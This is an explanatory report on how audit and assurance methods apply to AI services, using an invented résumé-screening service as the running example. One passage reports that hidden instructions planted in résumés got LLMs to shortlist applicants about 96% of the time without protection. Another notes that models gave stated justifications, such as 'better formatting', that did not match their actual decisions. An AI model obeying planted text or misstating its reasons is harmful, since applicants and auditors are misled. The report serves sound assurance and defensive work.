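# Internal and external audit of AI services: why conventional software audit falls short and how assurance standards might work

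## What an audit is and how conventional system audits work

In an audit, someone independent of the people responsible for a thing examines it against stated criteria and reports a finding. The most familiar example is the audit of a company's annual accounts, which an outside accountant checks against accounting rules before shareholders and lenders rely on them. Auditors have examined computer systems in a similar way for decades. Assurance is a narrower term for an independent practitioner's conclusion that raises a third party's confidence in a claim to a stated level. An audit for a company's own board may end in a list of findings, whereas assurance requires the practitioner to give a conclusion that someone else can use.

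An AI service is a trained model (a program whose behaviour is learned from data rather than written as rules by a programmer) together with the software, people and procedures through which an organisation offers or uses it. The question here is how far the audit methods for ordinary computer systems apply to such a service. Auditors also use AI in their own work, but this report covers only audits of AI.

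The example throughout is a service that screens job applicants. A software company, the provider, trains a model on records of past hiring and sells access to employers. An employer uploads application forms and interview recordings, the service returns a recommendation on each applicant, and the human resources department invites or rejects people partly on that basis. The employer did not build the model and has no easy way to check it, and the applicants know even less about it.

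Auditors in Japan began discussing how to audit AI early. On 25 September 2020, the Japan Deep Learning Association's study group on AI governance held a two-hour online session on audit and assurance. According to the association's *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #3* (2020), Takashi Akoshima of Japan Digital Design spoke on internal audit and Tomoharu Hase of the audit firm Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu spoke on external assurance, both in a personal capacity. Akoshima wanted auditors to examine the case for using AI before anyone inspects the system, and Hase set out what an assurance standard for AI would need. Hase later joined a study group at the University of Tokyo, which began work in June 2022. The university's Institute for Future Initiatives published the group's conclusions in October 2023 as *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*. Three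 of the group's six listed members were affiliated with Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu, so the text reflects the views of people who might sell such audits as well as those of academics.

### Testing, monitoring, certification and consulting

The provider of the screening service already checks its own product. Its engineers test it by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the output with what they expected. Once employers are using the service, the engineers also monitor it daily for errors and failures. An auditor may well use the records of this testing and monitoring as evidence, but the people doing these checks are responsible for the service, and nobody independent reports on the result.

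Certification comes closer to an audit because it includes one. A certification body audits an organisation against a published standard, such as one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and issues a certificate if the organisation conforms. The customer may see little more than that certificate. In Japan, another body examines the certifiers, according to the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives.

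A consultant may do the same fact-finding as an auditor, but generally only for the client's use and within a scope the consultant and client agree on, and the work tends to end in advice. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), a service that meets the definition of assurance cannot also be consulting, and accountants must not misuse the words "assurance", "audit" and "review" in reports on other kinds of work. The framework does not bind software vendors, and the term "AI audit" is still used loosely outside the profession.

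### The parties and the parts

Accountants call a single job of this kind an engagement, and an assurance engagement needs at least three parties. The responsible party, here the provider, answers for the thing being examined. The practitioner examines it. The intended users, such as an employer deciding whether to buy the screening service, rely on the practitioner's report to make their decisions.

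Some of these roles may overlap under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial figures, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition. The provider may commission the work and may be one of the intended users, but it cannot be the only one. The practitioner cannot hold any of the other roles. Those roles may all be held within one organisation. For instance, a supervisory board can ask for assurance about what the executive board has told it. Job applicants have a role only if the practitioner expects them to use the report.

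The subject matter is what the practitioner examines. ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, requires a subject matter that people can identify and evaluate consistently against the criteria. A provider's procedure for approving new versions of its model would qualify, but whether the service is good would not qualify until someone defined "good".

Criteria are the benchmarks for the evaluation, and the intended users must be able to see them. For example, a rule that nobody may release a new version without signed test results is a criterion. If the proposed criteria are unsuitable, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' framework allows the practitioner to report on only the part of the subject for which the criteria are suitable, the parties to select or develop better ones, or the client to ask for something other than assurance.

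The practitioner often checks someone else's claim about the subject matter. Suppose the provider's management states that every release in 2026 had prior approval, but two did not. The practitioner must then judge whether this misstatement is material, meaning large or serious enough to affect what readers decide.

Gathering more evidence may not make up for its poor quality. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' standard generally ranks records made at the time above later recollections, direct observation above answers to questions, and outside sources above inside ones, although an outsider can be ignorant or biased. Practitioners must also weigh evidence that contradicts the claim, and they may treat a refusal to confirm something in writing as evidence.

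The practitioner states the conclusion in a written report. If they find a material misstatement, they give a qualified conclusion ("except for..."), or an adverse one if the misstatement affects the subject matter as a whole. A practitioner who could not get the necessary evidence may have to decline to give a conclusion.

### How much confidence a report gives

An auditor can always do more work, so readers need to know how much was done. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, though not to zero, and then states an opinion. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything suggested a material misstatement. When the subject is a company's past financial figures, accountants call the first kind an audit and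 the second a review, but in systems work people use "audit" more broadly. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out a list of checks and reports the findings without an opinion.

The difference is easiest to see in the wording of the invented samples below, which all concern whether the provider of the screening service followed its own release policy.

| Engagement | What the reader gets | Sample wording |
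|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | An opinion | "In our opinion, the provider complied, in all material respects, with its release policy during 2026." |
| Limited assurance | A statement on whether anything came up | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the provider materially breached its release policy during 2026." |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Facts only | "We inspected the records of all 24 releases in 2026. For 23 we found an approval dated before the release. For one we found none." |

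Limited assurance reports ordinarily describe the practitioner's work in more detail than reasonable assurance reports do, because readers cannot judge a limited assurance conclusion without knowing what the practitioner examined.

Agreed-upon procedures leave judgment to the reader. The client and the practitioner settle the checks in advance, and the client acknowledges that they suit the purpose. *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for this work, includes a model report on purchasing. The practitioner obtains a list of 125 contracts and checks whether each of the 37 worth more than $25,000 received bids from at least three approved contractors. Thirty-six contracts pass. One, worth $65,000, was never put out to bid, and management explains that there was an emergency. The practitioner reports the fact and the explanation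 without judging whether the emergency was a good excuse or whether these were the right checks to make. The practitioner does not always have to be independent of the client.

Participants in the 2020 session discussed this cheaper option for AI because assurance focused on a provider's processes is expensive. But they also recognized that a report without an opinion may leave end users no more satisfied than before, according to the Japan Deep Learning Association.

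### A system audit, stage by stage

A system audit examines an information system and the way an organisation plans, builds, tests and runs it. Japan's economy ministry has had standards for system audits since 1985 and last revised them in 2023. Akoshima described the usual method in the 2020 session. The auditor goes through requirements, design, development, testing, preparation for release and operation, and reads the documents that staff wrote at each stage. The University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives observes that external auditors often arrive only after release. They then have to reconstruct the history from what staff left behind, and the date of a document matters as much as its contents, because a test plan written after the tests proves very little.

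Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company's payroll program pays overtime correctly. (All figures and dates here are invented.) The requirements, which the payroll manager signed in January of last year, set pay for hours above 40 a week at one and a half times the normal rate. The design specification, dated February, expresses this rule as a formula, and the auditor checks that the specification covers every requirement. The code repository documents the development stage by keeping every version of the program with its author and date. The test file should contain expected results worked out beforehand, the actual results, and the signature of someone authorized to accept them.

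Preparing the program for release also produces records, such as the payroll staff's acceptance of it, confirmation that the old data was transferred intact, and the decision to go live. After release, the auditor reads operating records such as error logs, access lists and change requests. Auditors call several of these steps controls, which are procedures intended to prevent or detect errors. A typical control is the approval of test results before release.

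An auditor can also check a system by recomputing its output. For example, if an employee worked 46 hours at $20 an hour, with hours beyond 40 paid at $30, the pay is $800 plus $180, and the payslip should show $980. If it shows $920, the program has paid overtime at the ordinary rate, and the auditor can find the line of code responsible. Anyone with the pay rule and the timesheet will get the same correct figure, and the auditor can repeat the calculation for the entire workforce in a spreadsheet. The University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives describes current system audits in general as checking whether the system produces the single value that follows from the input and the logic, with business requirements defining the correct answers.

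The other classic check traces a change in the code back to its approval. The auditor sees in the repository that a new version went live on 3 March of this year, with overtime starting at 38 hours instead of 40. The auditor then looks for the required records and finds that human resources asked for the change on 10 February, citing a new wage agreement. A programmer made it on 20 February. A colleague tested it on 26 February, calculating that the 46-hour week should now earn $1,000 and confirming that it did. The payroll manager approved the release on 1 March.

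The auditor checks the order of the dates. If the manager had signed on 5 March, two days after the release, the control would have failed even though the code was right. The auditor also checks the names. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* stresses that in change control for SOC 2, a widely used type of report, nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. The auditor starts with the changes to the program and looks for each one's approval, because starting with the approvals would miss any change that nobody approved.

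Each check makes the other more useful. Recomputing shows that the program was right for the sampled payslips, and a payroll program produces the same pay from the same inputs until someone changes it or its settings. If the auditor can account for every change, a correct result in April is good evidence that the program was also right in June.

### SOC reports

A company that buys payroll as an online service cannot easily do any of this, because the code and the records belong to the provider. The provider, in turn, cannot admit a separate auditor from every customer. Hase gave this as the reason for service organisation reports, for which the provider commissions one examination and shows the result to everyone who needs it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) defines the best-known family of these reports, called *System and Organization Controls* (SOC).

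A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect the customers' own financial reporting. Payroll is an example, since the wages end up in the customers' accounts. A SOC 2 report covers controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, and the provider of a screening service would more likely seek this one. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), it is restricted to the provider and to customers, business partners, regulators and others who already know enough about the system to understand it. A SOC 3 report covers the same ground as SOC 2 for the general public but omits the detailed tests and results, according to Open Exam Prep's study guide *17.3 SOC 1, SOC 2, SOC 3, and Cybersecurity Reports*. A customer vetting a supplier will usually want the SOC 2 report, and the Japan Deep Learning Association describes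 SOC 3 reports as rare.

In a SOC 1 or SOC 2 report, the provider describes its system, management asserts in writing that the description is fair and the controls are sound, and the auditor gives an opinion on those assertions. Hase was blunt that this opinion on controls does not guarantee users against harm from the system. The report may also have gaps that readers have to look for. If the provider of the screening service rents its servers from a cloud company, management can choose to leave the cloud company's controls out of a SOC 2 examination. Other controls are the customer's responsibility. For example, an employer might have to cancel the accounts of recruiters who have left.

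The AICPA is revising the criteria behind SOC 2, which date from 2017 and have guidance revised in 2022. In late October 2026 it proposed an update, with comments due by 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). In November it also proposed changes to the criteria for the provider's description of its system (O'Bannon, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). The AICPA is also looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that offers SOC services, and has promised action against any member whose audits fell short of professional standards. The allegations may prove unfounded, but a customer who accepts a SOC report without asking who did the audit is trusting an auditor they know little about.

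SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports each come in two types. A type 1 report covers whether suitable controls were in place on a single date. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, an auditor might check that the company withdrew one former employee's access and recorded doing so. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period, typically six to 12 months according to the Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025), and lists the auditor's tests and their results. For the payroll program, a type 1 report dated 30 June would confirm that a sensible approval procedure existed on that date. A type 2 report for the whole year would also cover the releases that went through the procedure, so the auditor's sample could include the change of 3 March.

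Even a type 2 report does not cover what happens after its reporting period ends. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' standard, a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period of the engagement, and the practitioner does not conclude whether the process will keep working. An employer who reads the screening service's 2026 type 2 report in March 2027 has evidence of how the provider approved releases in 2026, but no conclusion about the version that went live in February 2027.

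## Why an AI service does not fit the conventional system audit

The payroll audit depends on four conditions that auditors of ordinary systems can usually take for granted. The written requirements define each employee's correct pay. Auditors can trace the program's logic from requirement to code. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same answer. One organisation holds the evidence and can give it to the auditors.

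Auditing standards rely on these conditions too. AUASB's *ASA315 Appendix5 2020* (2021), an appendix to Australia's standard on assessing risk, lists helping a company "consistently apply predefined business rules" as one benefit of information technology. In the United States, the PCAOB, which regulates listed companies' auditors, allows a shortcut called benchmarking in its standard *AS 2201*. An auditor who has tested an automated control may rely on that test the next year without repeating it if the control has not changed and the company's controls over access, program changes and computer operations still work.

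The screening service fully meets none of the four conditions, but some of the failures matter much more than others. Engineers can remove most of the randomness if someone pays for it. There would still be no correct answer, even if the provider gave the auditor access to every file.

### No uniquely right score

The University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives points out that developers do not design AI systems to output unique, predefined values. Suppose the screening service gives an applicant 71 out of 100. An auditor cannot use the job description and the application to calculate that the score should have been 74.

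An auditor cannot establish the correct judgment by asking other judges, because they disagree. Some screening services now use a large language model (LLM), a general-purpose model that produces text, instead of a model trained only on hiring records. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) used three LLMs as stand-ins for recruiters with different standards and had them judge the same résumés. The three reached different final judgments on 39% of the résumés. This disagreement was among models rather than people, but an auditor who used one model's judgments as the answer key could report different errors from an auditor who used another's.

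Hiring results cannot fully show whether the service chose correctly either, because an employer sees how the people it hired turned out but never learns whether the people it rejected would have done well. Fairness also lacks a single standard to test against. The Institute for Future Initiatives distinguishes treating similar individuals alike from treating groups alike, and a service may not achieve both at once. Someone has to choose between these measures before the auditor can test for fairness, and employers have wide discretion over whom they want to hire.

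Ordinary software has unclear requirements too. A payroll manager may forget to say how overtime works on a public holiday, but can settle the question in one sentence, after which there is again one correct payslip. The provider cannot do the same for the applicant with 71 points. If it could write down the rule for a good applicant, it would hardly need to learn one from data.

A better objection is that auditors can test a service without a complete answer key. In metamorphic testing, software testers change an input in a known way and check that the output moves in the right direction. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, applied this idea to hiring. They generated résumés with exactly the qualifications required in real job descriptions, then made weaker copies by removing one to three of those qualifications and stronger copies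 by adding one to three preferred ones. A tester can then check whether the service ranks the more qualified résumé higher without knowing the correct score for either.

When the résumés differed by three qualifications, most of the nine models picked the better one more than 95% of the time. When they differed by only one, GPT-5 did so 83% to 90% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés, and Llama 3.3 70B only 44% to 50%. Most of the errors were refusals to choose, which do less harm than picking the weaker applicant if a person then reviews the case. Results were about nine percentage points lower on real résumés. The method is more useful than these figures because developers have since released newer models.

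The method also works only when one applicant has everything the other has and more, and better models will not remove this limit. Real applicants seldom differ in this way. For example, one may have the better degree while the other has two more years of experience. Castleman and colleagues therefore treat a good result as necessary for validity but not sufficient.

Statistical tests like this can replace recomputation, but the auditor then reports a rate rather than individual errors. One wrong payslip is an error in payroll, whereas everyone expects some wrong choices in screening. Whether 93 correct choices out of 100 is a pass depends on a threshold that somebody must set and defend. The Institute for Future Initiatives expects that an audit of recruitment AI could confirm only that results fall within such thresholds, while the public may expect assurance that the service is always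 right.

The threshold must also apply to the right output. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four LLMs on 210 résumés and asked for the judgment in six formats, including a score out of 100 and a shortlist-or-reject decision. For a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, but the same model shortlisted every version of the résumé when asked for a decision. An auditor would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether missing qualifications affected the model's judgment, depending on which output they tested. The score that best matched each model's own shortlist decisions also ranged from 53 to 73, so an employer cannot reuse one model's cutoff for another.

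### Logic that nobody can read

An auditor can trace a wrong payslip to a line of code. In the screening service, most of the code is for training and running the model. The model's behaviour comes from the training data and from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to the Institute for Future Initiatives, even if the provider discloses all of these, the calculations are likely to be too complex to assess fully.

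An auditor can read the table of rates in the PCAOB's example of an interest calculation and see what each entry does, but cannot do the same with training records. *AI Risk and Mitigation* (Alexiou, 2024) compares a change in training data to a change in code, because both determine how the system solves a problem. But the effect of a change in training data is hard to trace. With some types of model, a few wrong labels on cases near the line between acceptance and rejection can change results greatly, while wrong labels far from the line have little effect. The auditor of the screening service therefore needs to know who labelled past applicants as good hires, and by what criteria. This helps to explain where the model's behaviour came from, but the auditor cannot tell from it what the model will do.

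Asking an LLM for its reasons does not solve the problem. Roy and colleagues found that models' stated justifications often did not match their decisions. Castleman and colleagues found cases in which a model chose between equally qualified applicants and cited "better formatting", although the formatting was similar. Such an explanation may be useful evidence of a fault, but an auditor cannot use it in place of the overtime formula.

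Auditors have always had to deal with one opaque process, human judgment. Guidance from Chartered Accountants Ireland recommends manual controls where errors are hard to define or predict, but warns against assuming that people will apply them consistently. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* directs auditors who rely on manual controls to test that consistency, which they can do without knowing how the person applying the control thinks. Similarly, Alexiou points out that airline passengers trust aircraft they do not understand because of the track record.

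Auditors can assess an opaque system by testing how it behaves. *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, a Dutch article on IT auditing published in Compact, describes how they might do this for an invented loan-scoring service. The auditor compares approval rates between groups, tries unusual and hostile inputs, and builds a reference model to compare its results with the service's. Castleman and colleagues varied the signs of race and gender on equally qualified résumés and found unequal selection rates in several models without looking inside any of them. Alexiou therefore goes too far in writing that one cannot detect bias in a black box, though Castleman and colleagues could not establish the cause of the bias with this method.

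The track-record argument works less well for hiring than for aircraft, because people hear about crashes but nobody records the good applicants whom the service wrongly rejected.

Opacity also makes each test less informative. Once the auditor has read the overtime formula, a correct result for 46 hours is good evidence about 47, but a sensible score for one applicant is much weaker evidence about the next. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested six open models on résumés with the same evidence of competence but different wording, structure or polish, and found that decisions were unstable. The auditor therefore needs many more test cases, and they have to cover the ways applicants actually write.

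The Compact article also suggests that auditors calculate a sample of results by hand. They can do this for fixed rules around the model, such as whether a given risk score leads to automatic rejection, but not for the score itself, which most needs checking.

### Repeating the test

Hiromu Kitamura of the technology company NEC, another member of the Tokyo study group, said that an audit must give the same result whoever conducts it, according to JDLA's *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #6* (2023). He added that auditors of AI must be able to tell whether a result changed because the system learned something or because it malfunctioned.

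Developers may include random elements in training, so two runs with the same method can produce different models. An auditor who retrains the screening model from the provider's records may therefore not get an exact copy. This matters little if the provider has kept the original, because the auditor can test that instead.

Randomness in the output is more awkward. An LLM produces text in small units called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, the output is often not repeatable.

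Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, traced the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Using a different chip, or processing a different number of requests together, can change the order of addition. In one of their examples, "know" was a more likely next word than "have" in one run, by 49.75% to 43.91%, while in another run "have" was more likely, by 46.65% to 46.64%. One different word can then change the rest of the answer.

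The researchers ran four models on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, with temperature at zero. In the worst case, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy was about nine percentage points on one mathematics test, though it was about one point for the same model on another. When they switched from a 16-bit to a 32-bit number format, the variation almost disappeared.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes rounding as only part of the explanation. According to work it cites from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, the calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch of requests, but the server keeps changing the batch. An applicant's result could then depend on how busy the server was. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), however, describes exact repeatability as a tractable engineering problem, although one early solution made the system slower.

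The objection that a frozen model with fixed settings is nearly reproducible is therefore largely right. It is even stronger for a simple scoring model that does not draw tokens at random. But the auditor needs the exact model version, settings and hardware, and a provider that rents an LLM from another company may not control all of these. (Retraining after release is a separate problem.)

If exact repetition is impossible, the auditor can run each case many times. Roy and colleagues made 20 calls per résumé for this reason, even at zero temperature. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that variation between runs was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. In a service that answers "shortlist" or "reject" directly, results for borderline applicants would probably vary most, so the auditor should repeat those cases most often.

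Even perfect repeatability would not show that the service is consistent. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to compare two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. In two of the models, the effect was so large that a weaker résumé was more likely to be chosen if it came second. Two auditors who submitted the résumés in the same order could get the same result and both miss the fault.

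### Evidence spread across suppliers

The provider of the screening service may rent servers from one company and an LLM from another. It may use public software libraries, buy data from recruitment agencies and pay a contractor to label it. Some labels may come from its customers' human resources departments. The Institute for Future Initiatives expects contracts to make auditing several of these companies at once difficult, and it may be unclear who would pay for the audit. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company can see little of its supply chain because it has no contract with the firms there. The screening provider can ask its LLM supplier for records but has no obvious right to records from the supplier's data contractors.

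Payroll software also has components from outside companies. Under AS 2201, an auditor can obtain a report on the outside company's controls, test the customer's checks on that company's work, or visit the company and test the controls there. These procedures remain useful for AI services.

If a payroll provider's cloud company fails, employees may get their payslips late, but their overtime rate does not change. In a service that screens job applicants, the LLM supplier affects who gets an interview. Management may leave a cloud company's controls out of a SOC 2 report, but if it also left out the LLM supplier's, the report would not cover the supplier's controls over the component that makes the recommendations.

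Separate reports on every supplier might still miss some risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses AI may not know the risks its suppliers have created. The suppliers may withhold the information, probably for commercial reasons. They may not know about the risk themselves. Or the risk may arise only when someone combines their products. Better disclosure would help where suppliers withhold information, but no supplier can disclose a fault that appears only in the finished service.

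System prompts, for example, are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The LLM supplier may write some and the screening provider others, and neither necessarily sees them all. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. The position alone affected how the models described the groups and could alter how they ranked them for scarce resources. An auditor who tests the live service will see the combined effect of all the instructions but may be unable to tell whose instruction caused it.

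Better records would narrow the gap. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) endorses treating governance records, including those showing who approved a deployment and which risks they accepted, as evidence in their own right. It also cites Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which covers automatic logging in high-risk systems. Neither measure puts all the evidence in one place, so the auditor still has to find out who holds each record and whether the provider has a right to obtain it.

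### Prompts, tools and agents

So far the service only makes a recommendation. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) think a conventional model audit is enough for a system that only scores an application for a human decision-maker. The situation changes when the service becomes an agent, meaning a system that carries out a series of actions with little supervision. For example, the provider might add a model that searches the web for each applicant's past work and passes notes to a second model, which ranks the applicants and emails rejections.

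Even before that upgrade, an LLM creates a problem that payroll software does not have. A timesheet cannot rewrite the overtime rule, but a résumé can contain a hidden sentence telling the model to shortlist the applicant. Roy and colleagues found that such instructions succeeded about 96% of the time without protection, but below 6% when the system clearly marked the résumé text and told the model who had permission to change the rules. The success rate of insiders' unauthorized requests for exceptions fell from about 65% to 1%. The protections worked better on some models than on others, so the auditor cannot assume that the same wording will work after the provider switches models.

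This affects the separation of duties, an old control. A payroll auditor can check a list of who has permission to approve a change, but when a service enforces permissions partly through a prompt, the auditor must also test whether the model follows the prompt. The prompt needs an author, a version number and an approval, like any piece of code. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier arguments for managing prompts this way.

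Inspecting parts separately is also less useful with agents. According to *AgentLens* (2026), their risks often arise from interactions among prompts, tools, files and settings. *AgentAudit* (2026) says that checking only the final response is no longer enough and proposes examining the record of each step. In the upgraded service, the web search might return the work of someone with the same name. The ranking model could then use the notes correctly and still reject the wrong person. The auditor would have to retrace the steps to find the mistake.

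The system under audit usually produces that record, so Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered it. An agent's own account of what it did ranks lowest, and logs under the provider's control rank only a little higher. Logs that an outside witness has secured against later changes rank above these, and records from protected hardware, which makes fabrication difficult in the first place, rank highest.

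A genuine record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of 3,413 public web addresses in which 82 readings, though authentic, may have covered only part of the page. Of these, 74 had stopped at exactly the same size limit. Similarly, an untampered log might show only the first half of a long résumé, so the auditor needs to know what the logging software leaves out.

If an auditor uses other LLMs to check the service's work, they may miss the same errors as the service if they share its model family. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics to estimate how much such overlap matters. If *n* checkers have a correlation of *ρ* between their misses, they are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent checkers. With five checkers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5 / 3, or about 1.7, and adding more checkers at the same correlation would never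 bring it above two. The actual correlation in an audit would be hard to measure. The problem is older than LLMs. In a well-known experiment, 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

### What auditors can keep

Much of the conventional audit method still works, because an AI service runs on ordinary computers that staff log in to, change and sometimes break. Alexiou lists permissions, separation of duties, and change and incident management among the controls that still apply. Auditing Standard No. 12 warns of staff with excessive access, unauthorised program changes and lost data, all of which could affect a trained model. The Compact article also keeps the usual order of work, from defining the scope and assessing the risks to testing and reporting.

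The following table applies this to the screening service.

| Part of the payroll audit | Use in the screening service |
|---|---|
| Checking access rights | Keep, and include training data, model files and prompts |
| Checking security and backups | Keep, and confirm that staff can restore an old model with its exact settings |
| Tracing changes to their approval | Keep, and include parameters, prompts, cutoffs and the LLM supplier's version |
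| Inspecting test records | Keep the checks on dates and signatures, but replace single expected results with agreed pass rates |
| Recomputing results | Keep for fixed rules such as cutoffs, but replace with tests on many applicants for the model's own scores |
| Following a requirement into the code | Keep for the ordinary software, but replace with evidence about training data and behaviour for the model |

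Suppose the provider raises the service's shortlist cutoff from 60 to 65 and later installs a new model. For the cutoff, the auditor can confirm that a manager approved the change beforehand and that an applicant with 63 points no longer makes the shortlist. The auditor can check the approval of the new model in the same way, but if the applicant who had 63 points now scores 68, the auditor cannot tell from the approval whether the new score is better.

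## What retraining after release does to an audit result

An applicant who got 63 points from the screening service in January may get 68 in March for the same application. The obvious explanation is that the provider has retrained the released model, changing its parameters by training it on further data, but the score could also have changed for another reason. The University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives considers regular retraining characteristic of AI services, and warns that a service may be more or less accurate in use than when the auditor tested it. An auditor who wants to know whether January's findings still hold has to find out why the score changed.

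### Five kinds of change

The examples in this table are invented.

| Change | Example in the screening service | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Every quarter, the provider trains the model on recent hiring decisions and releases the result | A new model file, training data, test results and an approval |
| Learning during use | The model adjusts itself after each recruiter's decision | At best a log of adjustments, with no release for anyone to approve |
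| Drift around a fixed model | Applicants begin writing their cover letters with chatbots | No record of a change, only the stored applications and results |
| Replacement of the underlying model | The LLM supplier puts a new model behind the old name | Perhaps a notice from the supplier, perhaps nothing |
| Changes to prompts, tools or filters | An engineer rewrites the model's instructions | An entry in the code repository, if staff keep prompts there |

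Scheduled retraining is the easiest kind to audit because it resembles an ordinary software release. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, recommends that retrained models go live only after approval and that staff track the model version, input data and output. In its example, staff can trace a wrong result to version 4.2, whose training data ended in September 2024. A model that learns during use has no such releases, so unless the provider saves copies, the version that rejected someone may no longer exist a few days later.

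Drift can make an audit result out of date even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose the model learned that a well-written cover letter predicts a good hire. Once chatbots polish everyone's letters, good writing predicts very little, but the model still gives the same score for the same application. It will therefore pass all of last year's tests again, and the auditor can find the problem only by testing it on recent applications.

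A change of prompt can alter a service's behaviour within minutes, sometimes without anyone's approval. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt for the chatbot Grok reached users of X. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### New models under old names

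The screening provider may know least about what its LLM supplier does. Research on this began with models that had openly changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). In one task, they asked the models whether each of 1,000 whole numbers, half of them prime, was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 had stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

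The first version of the study used only 500 primes, and GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that on such a test, a model that always guesses "prime" gets every answer right and one that always guesses "composite" gets every answer wrong. When the essay tested both versions on 500 composite numbers without small factors, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither could really tell the two apart. The essay concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost ability.

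The balanced test in the revised study partly answers this, because giving the same answer every time would score only 50% and the March version did much better. The test still does not show whether the June version had lost an ability or stopped using it. This distinction matters less to an auditor than it did in the public argument, because an employer sees only the model's behaviour. Even according to the essay, either kind of change can break a product built on the model.

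These two versions had different dates in their names, so anyone could see that they were different. To detect unannounced changes, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that treats the model as a source of random answers. The tester collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service, using the same prompts. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they match. The tester then calculates:

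D = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. The tester works out how large D could get by chance and reports a difference only if the observed D is larger. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as model compression or a hidden watermark.

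The researchers then tested 31 endpoints, each an address where a company offers a particular model to other companies' software. Each endpoint ran one of four Llama models, whose weights (parameters) are published by their developer, Meta. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 gave answers detectably different from those produced by Meta's own weights. Some differed as much as if the company had substituted another model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, whose endpoints all passed.) An audit of Meta's published model may not apply to a service whose answers differ, though the difference does not prove that the service is worse.

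In later work, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens of the answer. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of them among OpenAI's 19. All but three of the changes affected models with published weights, where users might expect the most stability. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

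*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, detected from the models' answers alone. The public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI began sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one on 29 January 2026. A screening provider that relied on the model's name and didn't read the changelog would have missed the change.

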